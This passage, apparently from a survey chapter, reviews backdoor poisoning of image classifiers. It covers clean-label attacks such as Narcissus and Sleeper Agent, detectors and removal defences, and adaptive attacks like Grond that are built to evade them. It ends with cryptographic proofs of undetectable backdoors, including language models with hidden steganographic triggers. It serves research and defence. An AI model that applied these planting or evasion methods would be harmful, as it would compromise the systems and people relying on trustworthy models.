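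The attacker computes both gradients on a surrogate model, but these gradients go out of date as the victim's weights change during training on the poisoned data. Souri and colleagues therefore retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while altering the images. They also chose to alter the images with the largest gradients, which affect training most. Together, these steps raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 85%, with 1% of the training set poisoned and no pixel value changed by more than 16 levels. On ImageNet, with 0.05% poisoned, the ASR was 44%.

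Souri and colleagues report that individual results varied widely around these averages, with the attack working on almost every patched image in some cases and very few in others, depending largely on the pair of classes.

### A trigger that suits its class

The attacks above all start with an arbitrary patch and work to attach it to a class. Zeng and colleagues instead designed the trigger to suit the class. Their attack, Narcissus, looks for one pattern δ that makes a surrogate model f_s more confident about every target-class image x:

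δ* = the δ that minimises Σ loss(f_s(x + δ), t), summed over target-class images

Narcissus makes trucks look more like trucks to the model, whereas Turner and colleagues made them look less so. The Narcissus pattern is faint noise that covers the whole image and consists of features the model already associates with the class. Adding it moves an image towards the middle of the class, so the pattern depends little on where the boundaries with other classes lie.

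This greatly reduces what the attacker has to know. They need examples of the target class and a rough idea of the task, such as face recognition, but no images from the victim's other classes. Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on a public dataset that shared no classes with the victim's, fine-tuned it briefly on the target class, and then optimised the pattern. The pattern changed pixel values by up to 16 levels in the training images, and they tripled its strength at test time, to a maximum of 48 levels.

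With 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 97.4%. On PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 public figures, three images were enough for 99.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 images gave 85.8%.

The table shows the main results each group reported for its own attack. The success rates are not directly comparable, because the Saha and Souri attacks each redirected one chosen source class, while the others redirected all classes.

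| Attack | Dataset and training | Poison rate | ASR | What the attacker had to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.15% (75 images) | Over 50% for half of the classes | Architecture, training method, similar data from all classes |
| Saha and colleagues | Pairs of ImageNet classes, last layer only | About 6% (100 images) | 56% | The exact pretrained network, images of both classes |
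| Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1% (500 images) | 85% | The training data and the architecture |
| Souri and colleagues | ImageNet, from scratch | 0.05% | 44% | The same |
| Zeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.05% (25 images) | 97% | Target-class images and the general task |
| Zeng and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, from scratch | 0.05% (50 images) | 86% | The same |

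### The 2020 benchmark

The two attacks from 2019 did badly when other researchers changed the conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first re-created each attack in close to its original setting. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 86% of the time and Saha and colleagues' 69%. They then applied the same rules to both attacks. The attacker could change no pixel value by more than 8 levels, and the victim used a standard network with ordinary crops and flips. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the success rates fell to 1.0% and 2.7%.

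Saha and colleagues had never claimed that their attack would survive training from scratch, but it also did badly in the setting they designed it for, where the victim retrains only the last layer of a network that the attacker knows. Its success rate in that setting was 10% under the common rules. In the original experiment, replacing AlexNet with a ResNet-18 was alone enough to lower the success rate to 18%.

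The benchmark put Turner and colleagues' attack at a greater disadvantage. The limit of 8 levels applied to both the patch and the other changes, so the trigger in the training data was very faint. The benchmark also specified a 5 × 5 patch, and Turner and colleagues had found that a patch in one corner fails when the victim crops and flips the images. Their four-corner version might have done better. Still, when Souri and colleagues repeated the comparison with a limit of 16 levels, the two older attacks had an average success rate of about 4% across three networks, compared with 80% for Sleeper Agent.

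Sleeper Agent worked when the victim trained from scratch, but less well when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture. Poisoned images made with one ResNet-18 gave an average ASR of only 30% on other networks. Using several surrogates with different architectures, none of them the victim's, raised this to 54%. Narcissus transferred much better in Zeng and colleagues' tests, with an ASR between 82% and 100% for all nine combinations of three surrogate and three victim architectures.

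### Would a careful inspector notice?

A picture can match its label and still look tampered with. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed examples from two supposedly clean-label attacks, both targeted and without a trigger. One had made a cat unrecognisable, and the other had covered an aeroplane in noise.

The backdoor attacks are subtler, but there is little evidence that people would miss them. Saha and colleagues call their poisoned images almost impossible to detect by eye, and Turner and colleagues say that all the images they inspected matched their labels. We can't tell from either claim what a suspicious outsider would notice. The panels described earlier caught nearly all the images with SIG's stripes, which are only slightly stronger. Irregular noise of up to 16 levels is probably harder to spot than regular stripes, but it could still be visible.

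Souri and colleagues responded to this objection by re-running their attack with smaller changes. At 8 levels, the ASR fell from 85% to 37%. Narcissus still had an ASR of about 31% at only 2 levels, a change very few people could see in a photograph. But Narcissus magnifies the trigger at test time. Zeng and colleagues assume that nobody examines live inputs as closely as training data, which is doubtful where a person also sees the input.

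### What newer attacks have changed

Recent clean-label attacks have closed most of the gap with dirty-label ones on the standard image benchmarks, although *HalluProbe* (2026) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker.

The simplest of them comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next stands out statistically even when it is faint. Yang and colleagues score a pattern g, whose values lie between −1 and 1, by

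λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, the second runs over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A squared difference is largest when one pixel is 1 and its neighbour is −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair, so no pattern scores higher. The attacker can therefore design the trigger without a surrogate model or any data, and needs only some target-class images to put it on.

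Adding a checkerboard of 10 levels to 20 CIFAR-10 images gave an ASR of 95.7%. The same pattern fooled a clean model only 5.2% of the time, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the effect. The attack also worked on three other convolutional networks, with an ASR of 89% to 99%, but was weaker on two transformers, with ASRs of 50% and 36%. It required far more poisoned images when the photographs were larger. On 100 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues reached 83.8% by altering 520 images, which is 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class.

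Yang and colleagues report that a modified trigger still works against defences designed with the attack in mind. But the basic checkerboard, like any pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, disappears if the victim shrinks the images to half their size by averaging neighbouring pixels.

Feng and colleagues tested their attack with correctly labelled poisoned images at a rate of 0.01%, or five CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker knew neither the victim's architecture nor its data, the attack success rate was at least 99% on convolutional networks and 88% to 90% on transformers. On Tiny-ImageNet, the convolutional networks lost about 3 to 6 points of clean accuracy. Ten correctly labelled images in a set of 100,000 are very unlikely to cause such a drop, so something else probably differed between the poisoned and clean models.

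Both groups also re-tested Narcissus, and the results are hard to reconcile. Zeng and colleagues had reported an ASR of 97% with 25 images. Feng and colleagues measured 39% at their much lower poison rate, but Yang and colleagues measured only 0.5% with 20 images and a limit of 10 levels. Yang and colleagues chose a different target class and magnified the trigger less at test time, which may explain part of the difference. A fainter trigger alone can't explain it, given Zeng and colleagues' result at 2 levels. Turner and colleagues' attack and Sleeper Agent also scored below 1% in Yang and colleagues' comparison, which is less surprising because both were designed for more images.

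Other researchers have made Narcissus work. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports working triggers for CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. But the attack's success evidently depends on details of the set-up. Schwarzschild and colleagues made the same criticism of the attacks of 2019.

Other work has used correctly labelled poison in new settings, including attacks on object detectors. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) considers developers who add generated images to their training sets. Its attack plants the trigger in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found that adding a modest number of correctly labelled examples to a dirty-label attack made the backdoor much harder for software to detect. The attacker did not need a surrogate model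 to do this.

Correct labels hinder automated defenses as well as human inspectors. In *LoRA as Oracle*, every method tested failed to identify the class targeted by the Narcissus attack. Once the defender knew the class, the proposed method could remove the backdoor. The alternatives could too, but they lowered accuracy by 18 to 76 points.

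## Backdoors built to pass automated detectors

Hidden triggers and correct labels make poisoned images hard to spot by eye. A defender can instead examine how the network responds to the images, and several programs do this automatically. But *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every such program has to assume something about the data or the attack, because the task is otherwise ill-defined. Without an assumption, for example, a program can't rule out that real speed-limit signs have yellow squares on them. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to build a backdoor that violates it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

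### Four detectors and their assumptions

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assumed that poisoned examples form a separate group in the latent representation. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the latent representation R(x) of every image, and takes one class at a time. Within the class, the defender subtracts the average representation R̄ and finds v, the direction in which the representations vary most. Each image then gets a score:

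score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and trains a new model on the rest.

This works because the poisoned images increase the variance of the class in one direction. If they make up a share ε of the class and their average is a distance d from the clean average, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. When that is large enough, v points roughly along this line and the poisoned images score highest. Tran and colleagues proved that the groups can be separated if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This means d has to be about 8σ if 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ if 1% is. The condition is therefore harder to meet when the attacker uses fewer images.

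In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Their method missed at most seven of them, and the retrained models responded to the trigger about as rarely as clean models did. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because the trigger stands out only after the trained network amplifies it.

Activation Clustering relies on the same assumption. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network labels a real truck and a patched frog "truck" for different reasons, and that its activations should differ as a result. The defender takes the last hidden layer's activations for each class, compresses them to a few numbers per image, and splits them into two clusters. This splits clean classes too, so the defender still has to check whether either cluster is poisoned.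 Clean classes tended to split about evenly, so an uneven split suggests poisoning. A slower check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster, then use it to label that cluster's images. If the new model labels most of these "trucks" as frogs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, examines a finished model and doesn't need the training data. It assumes that a backdoor gives every input a short route to the target class. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images there, using the mask m and pattern p from the patch formula for BadNets:

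minimise Σ loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · (size of m)

If nine classes needed patches of 80 to 120 pixels and "truck" needed only 9, the defender would suspect a backdoor with "truck" as its target class. An anomaly index measures how far the smallest patch lies from the median, relative to the usual spread. A value above 2 counts as a detection.

STRIP, also from 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends the incoming image with a series of clean images and compares the predictions. Blending a frog with a ship, then a horse, then a car should produce varied predictions, but if the frog image carries a trigger that survives blending, the model keeps predicting the attacker's target class, such as "truck". STRIP measures this variety by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i, and treats low entropy as suspicious. An even split between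 two classes has an entropy of 1, while 99% confidence in one class and 1% in another gives 0.08. Zhou, Ye and colleagues note in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) that the entropy threshold for flagging an input is hard to set, and that blending can damage the trigger.

| Detector | Assumption | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the latent representation | The training data and a limit on how much of it is poisoned |
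| Activation Clustering | The same | The training data |
| Neural Cleanse | One small patch sends every image to the target class | The model's weights and some clean images |
| STRIP | The trigger still dominates after blending | The model's outputs and some clean images |

### A new trigger for every image

Neural Cleanse and STRIP fail if each trigger works on only one image. Nguyen and Tran built a backdoor with this property in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a year before WaNet. They trained a second network alongside the classifier to generate a separate trigger for each image, which works only on that image.

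During training, about a tenth of the images get their own trigger and the target label. Another tenth get a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. The remaining images are clean. The classification loss covers all three kinds, and a second term keeps the triggers varied:

total loss = classification loss + λ · ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

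Here x and x′ are two different images. The fraction becomes very large if g gives them almost the same trigger. When Nguyen and Tran left this term out, g generated the same trigger for every image. The classifier then had to produce two different outputs for the same kind of input, and training failed.

With both parts, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 99.3% and clean accuracy was 94.7%. The model still classified images with a mismatched trigger correctly 88.2% of the time. The Neural Cleanse anomaly index stayed below 2 on all three datasets. When the model was trained without mismatched triggers, any trigger worked on any image and the index rose to 9.43, which made the backdoor easy to detect. STRIP failed because blending changed the image so that its trigger no longer matched, and the entropies covered a range similar to those of a clean model.

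The attacker has to control training. They also have to run g on every image they want misclassified, so they can't print a single sticker that works on any sign. Nguyen and Tran acknowledged that the triggers looked unnatural, so a person might notice them even if automated detectors miss the backdoor.

### Merging the two groups

An attacker who controls training can also target the separation that Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering depend on. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a discriminator D, a small network that looks at a latent representation H(x) and guesses whether the input had a trigger. The classifier minimises

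loss(f(x), y) − λ · loss_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

where y is the label the attacker wants and B(x) is 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a clean one. The discriminator is trained to make loss_D small. The minus sign rewards the classifier for making it large, so the classifier learns representations that the discriminator can't tell apart.

Tan and Shokri tried this with two architectures on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Against an ordinary backdoor, Spectral Signatures removed 98% to 99% of the poisoned images, and the retrained models had an ASR of at most 1.5%. Against the new attack, it removed 31% to 53%, and the ASR after retraining was 90% to 97%. Deleting the same number of images from the target class at random would have removed about as many of the poisoned images or more, because the defense deleted nearly half of that class in CIFAR-10 and more than two thirds of it in the traffic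 signs.

Activation Clustering did no better. Tan and Shokri scored its clusters from 0, for a random split, to 1, for perfect separation. The scores fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.0006 and 0.64, and the attack success rate after retraining rose from at most 1.9% to between 74% and 96%.

The threat model is awkward because the defender has the attacker's poisoned dataset but filters it using the model the attacker trained. A defender with that dataset could ignore the supplied model and train a new one. That training would not involve the discriminator, and the data would contain only an ordinary patch attack, which both detectors caught.

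### Triggered examples with their true labels

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found a way to blur the two groups by changing only the data. The attacker puts the trigger on images from every class but gives only some of them the target label:

label = target class with probability 1 − η, true class with probability η

If η is 0.5, half of the triggered frogs are labelled "truck" and half "frog", so the rule "trigger means truck" no longer fits the data. The model must also use the rest of the image, so its representations of poisoned images mix trigger and ordinary features instead of being dominated by the trigger.

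The correctly labelled examples also weaken the attack. Qi and colleagues compensated by using a weaker trigger in training than at test time, an idea from the early work on blended triggers. In Adaptive-Blend, they divided the trigger picture into 16 pieces and blended a random half of them into each poisoned image at a ratio of 0.15. At test time they used the whole picture at 0.2. In Adaptive-Patch, each poisoned image got one of four faded patches, and test images got two at full strength. Varying the trigger also makes the poisoned images less likely to form a cluster.

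The table shows the share of wrongly labelled triggered images that each detector removed from CIFAR-10. Every attack used 150 of these images, and the adaptive attacks also used 150 or 300 triggered images with true labels. SCAn and SPECTRE, both from 2021, are more sophisticated detectors that rely on the same separation.

| | BadNets | Ordinary blending | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
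| ASR with no defence | 99.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Removed by Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Removed by Activation Clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed by SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed by SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8% | 5.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Activation Clustering completely failed to detect ordinary blending, so an attacker could evade it without an adaptive attack. SPECTRE is the harder test, and it detected all six older attacks in the comparison.

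The adaptive attacks work only within a narrow range of settings. They became much easier to detect with 1,000 wrongly labelled images instead of 150. When Adaptive-Blend used no correctly labelled triggered images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison, and when it used 450, the ASR fell to 56.5%. Qi and colleagues also still found some difference between the groups when they used the true labels to look for it. The attacks also still need wrong labels on the 150 images that implant the backdoor.

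Clean-label attacks can get past a latent detector without being designed to evade it. When Saha and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, they specified which class was poisoned and let the detector flag 135 of the 800 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the 100 poisoned images. The attack gives poisoned images unusual representations, but evidently not unusual enough for Spectral Signatures to detect. However, correct labels alone don't guarantee that poisoned images will escape detection. In Qi and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image from Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack.

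### Removing the backdoor from the weights

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Pruning deletes the neurons that seem responsible for it. Fine-tuning on clean images is meant to stop the model from responding to the trigger. Neither method requires the defender to know the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including nine removal methods. They wanted to know whether hiding a backdoor in the input or the latent representation also hides it in the weights. To find the neurons involved, they measured how much each one's output changes when the trigger is added:

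change in neuron k = average of ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(T(x))‖ over some clean images x

Most backdoored models had a few neurons with very large values. Deleting these neurons removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy in all ten attacks tested. A real defender can't calculate these values because doing so requires the trigger, but a good removal method may find many of the same neurons indirectly.

The next table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each of four removal methods, with 5% of the training set poisoned. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the model. CLP deletes channels whose weights could greatly amplify a small change in the input, and it needs no data. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights.

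| Attack | Access the attacker needs | No defence | Fine-Pruning | CLP | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data only | 100% | 72% | 49% | 44% | 3% |
| Blending | Data only | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Turner and colleagues | Data only | 100% | 94% | 0% | 89% | 2% |
| Narcissus | Data only | 100% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 24% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Data only | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 22% |
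| WaNet | Training control | 99% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Input-aware triggers | Training control | 97% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Grond (described below) | Training control | 98% | 100% | 88% | 94% | 80% |

All of these methods removed WaNet and the input-aware attack, even though both are among the hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger response inside the network to work, and that this response reveals it. Their result for the input-aware attack contradicts that of Nguyen and Tran, who introduced the attack and reported that Fine-Pruning failed against it. The procedures may explain the difference, since Nguyen and Tran described only pruning, while Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model afterwards.

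FT-SAM looks close to a general defense in this table, and it lowers clean accuracy by about two points on average. It did less well on larger photographs. On 200 ImageNet classes, Narcissus still had an ASR of 83% after FT-SAM, and the best of the three removal methods tried there left it at 56%. This is the most worrying result in the study for people who train on images from the web, because Narcissus needs only poisoned data. On German traffic signs, FT-SAM was more effective against most attacks but lowered clean accuracy by as much as seven points.

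### Spreading the backdoor across the network

Attackers who control training can make a backdoor that survives pruning. Tan and Shokri had already shown a simple version against a method that compares each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered inputs, then deletes the neurons with the largest difference. Scaling a neuron's activations scales this difference by the same factor. They retrained the model so that the backdoor neurons had about one hundred-thousandth of their former activation but still produced the attack. The method then deleted useful neurons first, and clean accuracy collapsed while the backdoor survived.

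That trick works against one pruning rule. Xu and colleagues' own attack, Grond, is meant to withstand many kinds of removal. It uses correctly labelled images and a trigger like the one in Narcissus, limited to 8 levels. After each pass through the training data, the attacker calculates a score σ for every channel, an upper limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input, and applies this rule:

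if σ(channel) > mean(σ) + u · std(σ), replace the channel's weights with the layer's average

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the layer, and u is a fixed threshold. In effect, the attacker repeatedly runs a pruning defence during training. Any channel that starts to specialise in the trigger loses its weights, so the model can keep the backdoor only by spreading it over many ordinary channels.

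Grond's ASR averaged 92% after four pruning methods and 93% after five kinds of fine-tuning. In one architecture, FT-SAM cut the ASR to 2% without Grond's own repeated pruning, but only to 92% with it. Xu and colleagues also gave the defender the real trigger and deleted the neurons that responded to it most, but clean accuracy fell along with the ASR.

Neural Cleanse flagged five of 20 Grond models when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and one of 20 at 0.5%. Four other model detectors did little better, and none flagged more than five of 20 at any poison rate. One of them, Unicorn, tends to report every class as a target even in a clean model, so its detections are weak evidence of a backdoor. The attacker must run the training to get these results, because someone who can only contribute images to a dataset cannot reset the weights.

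### How defenders have responded

Defenders who train their own models have more options than those who receive a finished one. In a defence called CT, the defender mixes the suspect data with batches of clean images that have random labels. The random labels stop the model from learning what each class looks like, but they leave the link between trigger and target class intact because none of the clean images contains a trigger. The defender therefore suspects any training image whose given label the model still predicts.

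Xu and colleagues found that CT caught all 500 BadNets images at a poison rate of 1%, with 73 false alarms among 49,500 clean images. It also caught 494 of 500 from an attack based on Adaptive-Patch, which had defeated all four latent detectors. At 0.3%, it caught only 86 of 150 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3,825 clean ones. On Grond's data at 1%, CT caught only 208 of 500 poisoned images and raised 6,690 false alarms. Grond's trigger consists of features of the target class, so the random labels disrupt it along with everything else. An attacker with access only to data could use the same kind of trigger.

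Researchers are also still improving the older detectors. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Spectral Signatures to models of source code, where attacks that poisoned 1% of the data reached an ASR of 100%. Zhou and colleagues addressed STRIP's problem with damaged triggers by cutting out the most influential part of an input and pasting it whole onto clean images. If the model's predictions for those images change, the defender has probably found a trigger and can use it to retrain just the normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. They tested the detector on patch triggers, and it needs a trigger that works on more than one image.

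A buyer who gets only a program or a remote service can't inspect the training data, fine-tune the model or run Neural Cleanse. DeBackdoor, the trigger search from 2025, is designed for this situation. Popovic and colleagues assume that the buyer has one copy of the model, a few clean images and no access to the weights. The search uses a smooth approximation of the ASR, because a slightly better trigger often changes no labels and so leaves the ASR itself unchanged. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. It can also look for backdoors that affect only one source class or send each class to a different target. But the buyer has to specify the general types of trigger to try, so the search doesn't cover types that nobody has thought of.

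Claims that an attack resists removal need the same scrutiny as claims about detectors. In 2026, Feng and colleagues rated WaNet as resistant to model repair, but Xu and colleagues had earlier cut its attack success rate to below 5% with each of the nine removal methods they tried. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing every defence against attackers who know about it, and using several defences together. For example, a developer with the weights and a few hundred trusted images could search the model for a trigger, then fine-tune the model whatever the search finds.

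## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Grond and the other attacks in the previous section evade particular detectors, but a better detector might still catch them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs backdoors and proves that no efficient detector can find them without breaking standard cryptography.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. It can use the key to tell any applicant how to change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

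### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor in this theory consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that the model classifies differently. The trigger can therefore differ for every input.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. Let A be a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The definition requires that

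|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]| is negligible

A test that flags every model catches every backdoor, but it flags honest models just as often, so the difference between the two rates is zero. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

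How hard a backdoor is to detect depends on what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In the white-box version, the tester has the architecture, every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a tester with the weights can also run any query.

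### A digital signature as the trigger

The first construction works for any classifier, but only against black-box testers. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check a signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the signing key.

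Goldwasser and colleagues divide the input into three parts: the main content w, one bit y that encodes the output the attacker wants, and some unimportant bits σ with room for a signature. The backdoored model then follows this rule:

- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output the class that y encodes;
- otherwise, output whatever the original model would.

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. A trigger search like DeBackdoor's cannot gradually improve a candidate trigger, because an almost valid signature has no more effect than random bits.

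The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. By contrast, anyone who sees the yellow square in BadNets can copy it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

The signature check is still part of the network, however, so someone who examines the weights may find it. They could then reject the model, even though they couldn't produce a trigger.

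Fine-tuning may not remove the check. The check never accepts the victim's training inputs, so with suitable activation functions the gradient for its weights is zero and training doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so every gradient is zero. But a buyer might be suspicious of a network that consists of three identical parts and doesn't change at all under fine-tuning.

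*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version that worked for image classification, but checking the signatures took a lot of extra computation. To make the signature less fragile, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes, which can recover a message after some of its bits have changed.

### Random weights with a hidden pattern

The second construction defeats white-box testers, but it covers far fewer models. The main version applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never changes them, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The model is

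h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where each gᵢ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution and each bᵢ is a random shift.

The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. If gᵢ · s is 3.5, this increases the angle inside the cosine by 2π × 3.5 = 7π. Adding an odd multiple of π to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine. This sign reversal happens in every hidden unit, so the sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

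To detect the backdoor, a tester has to notice that the vectors gᵢ follow a pattern along one unknown direction in a very high-dimensional space. In every other direction they look ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an efficient test would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Spectral Signatures and similar methods therefore can't find the pattern. A related construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Its security depends on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint signal confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

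This backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get s. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make the more serious criticism that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the same model than the key provides. If so, the backdoor is undetectable but gives the attacker no power that outsiders lack.

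### What the attacker has to control

These guarantees require an attacker who controls training. For the signature backdoor, the attacker modifies the finished model. For the backdoor in random Fourier features, the attacker can use exactly the data and algorithm the customer specified, tampering only with the random numbers.

A customer could respond by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them and followed the algorithm. Alternatively, several independent servers could generate the numbers together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also doesn't protect a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the method, because there is no agreed algorithm to check against.

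### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) combines the advantages of the two constructions. It assumes that honest companies obfuscate their models before release to protect trade secrets and training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unintelligible. The paper uses a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with identical behaviour.

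If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor after any training procedure that ends with obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by hiding the trigger in text with steganography. They call their constructions purely theoretical, since obfuscation of this strength is far too slow for practical use. The proof also compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one, so it doesn't cover buyers who insist on ordinary, unobfuscated weights.

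Bogdanov and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor without obfuscation. Their result covers networks of any depth whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers to m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values. The attacker chooses a secret vector z of 1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. Finding any such pair without z is as hard as certain lattice problems.

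Their backdoor is "statistically" undetectable, which means that even unlimited computing power barely helps the tester. But the tester's advantage isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the advantage is roughly √(m/n), and an efficient test comes close to achieving it. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, so a tester shown a clean or backdoored model at random would be right about 55% of the time.

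The attacker also has less control than in most backdoor attacks. The key makes the model treat two different inputs as almost the same, but it doesn't let the attacker choose which class the model assigns to an input.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can see | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | Outputs only | No |
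| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random, untrained weights | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network, if honest trainers also obfuscate | Weights | No |
| Colliding inputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Yes, by subtraction |

Two other papers from 2026 address image classifiers closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the sparse-PCA approach to pretrained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies a related idea to convolutional networks and transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that such work relies on different assumptions, and that some of the evidence for undetectability is experimental.

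### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

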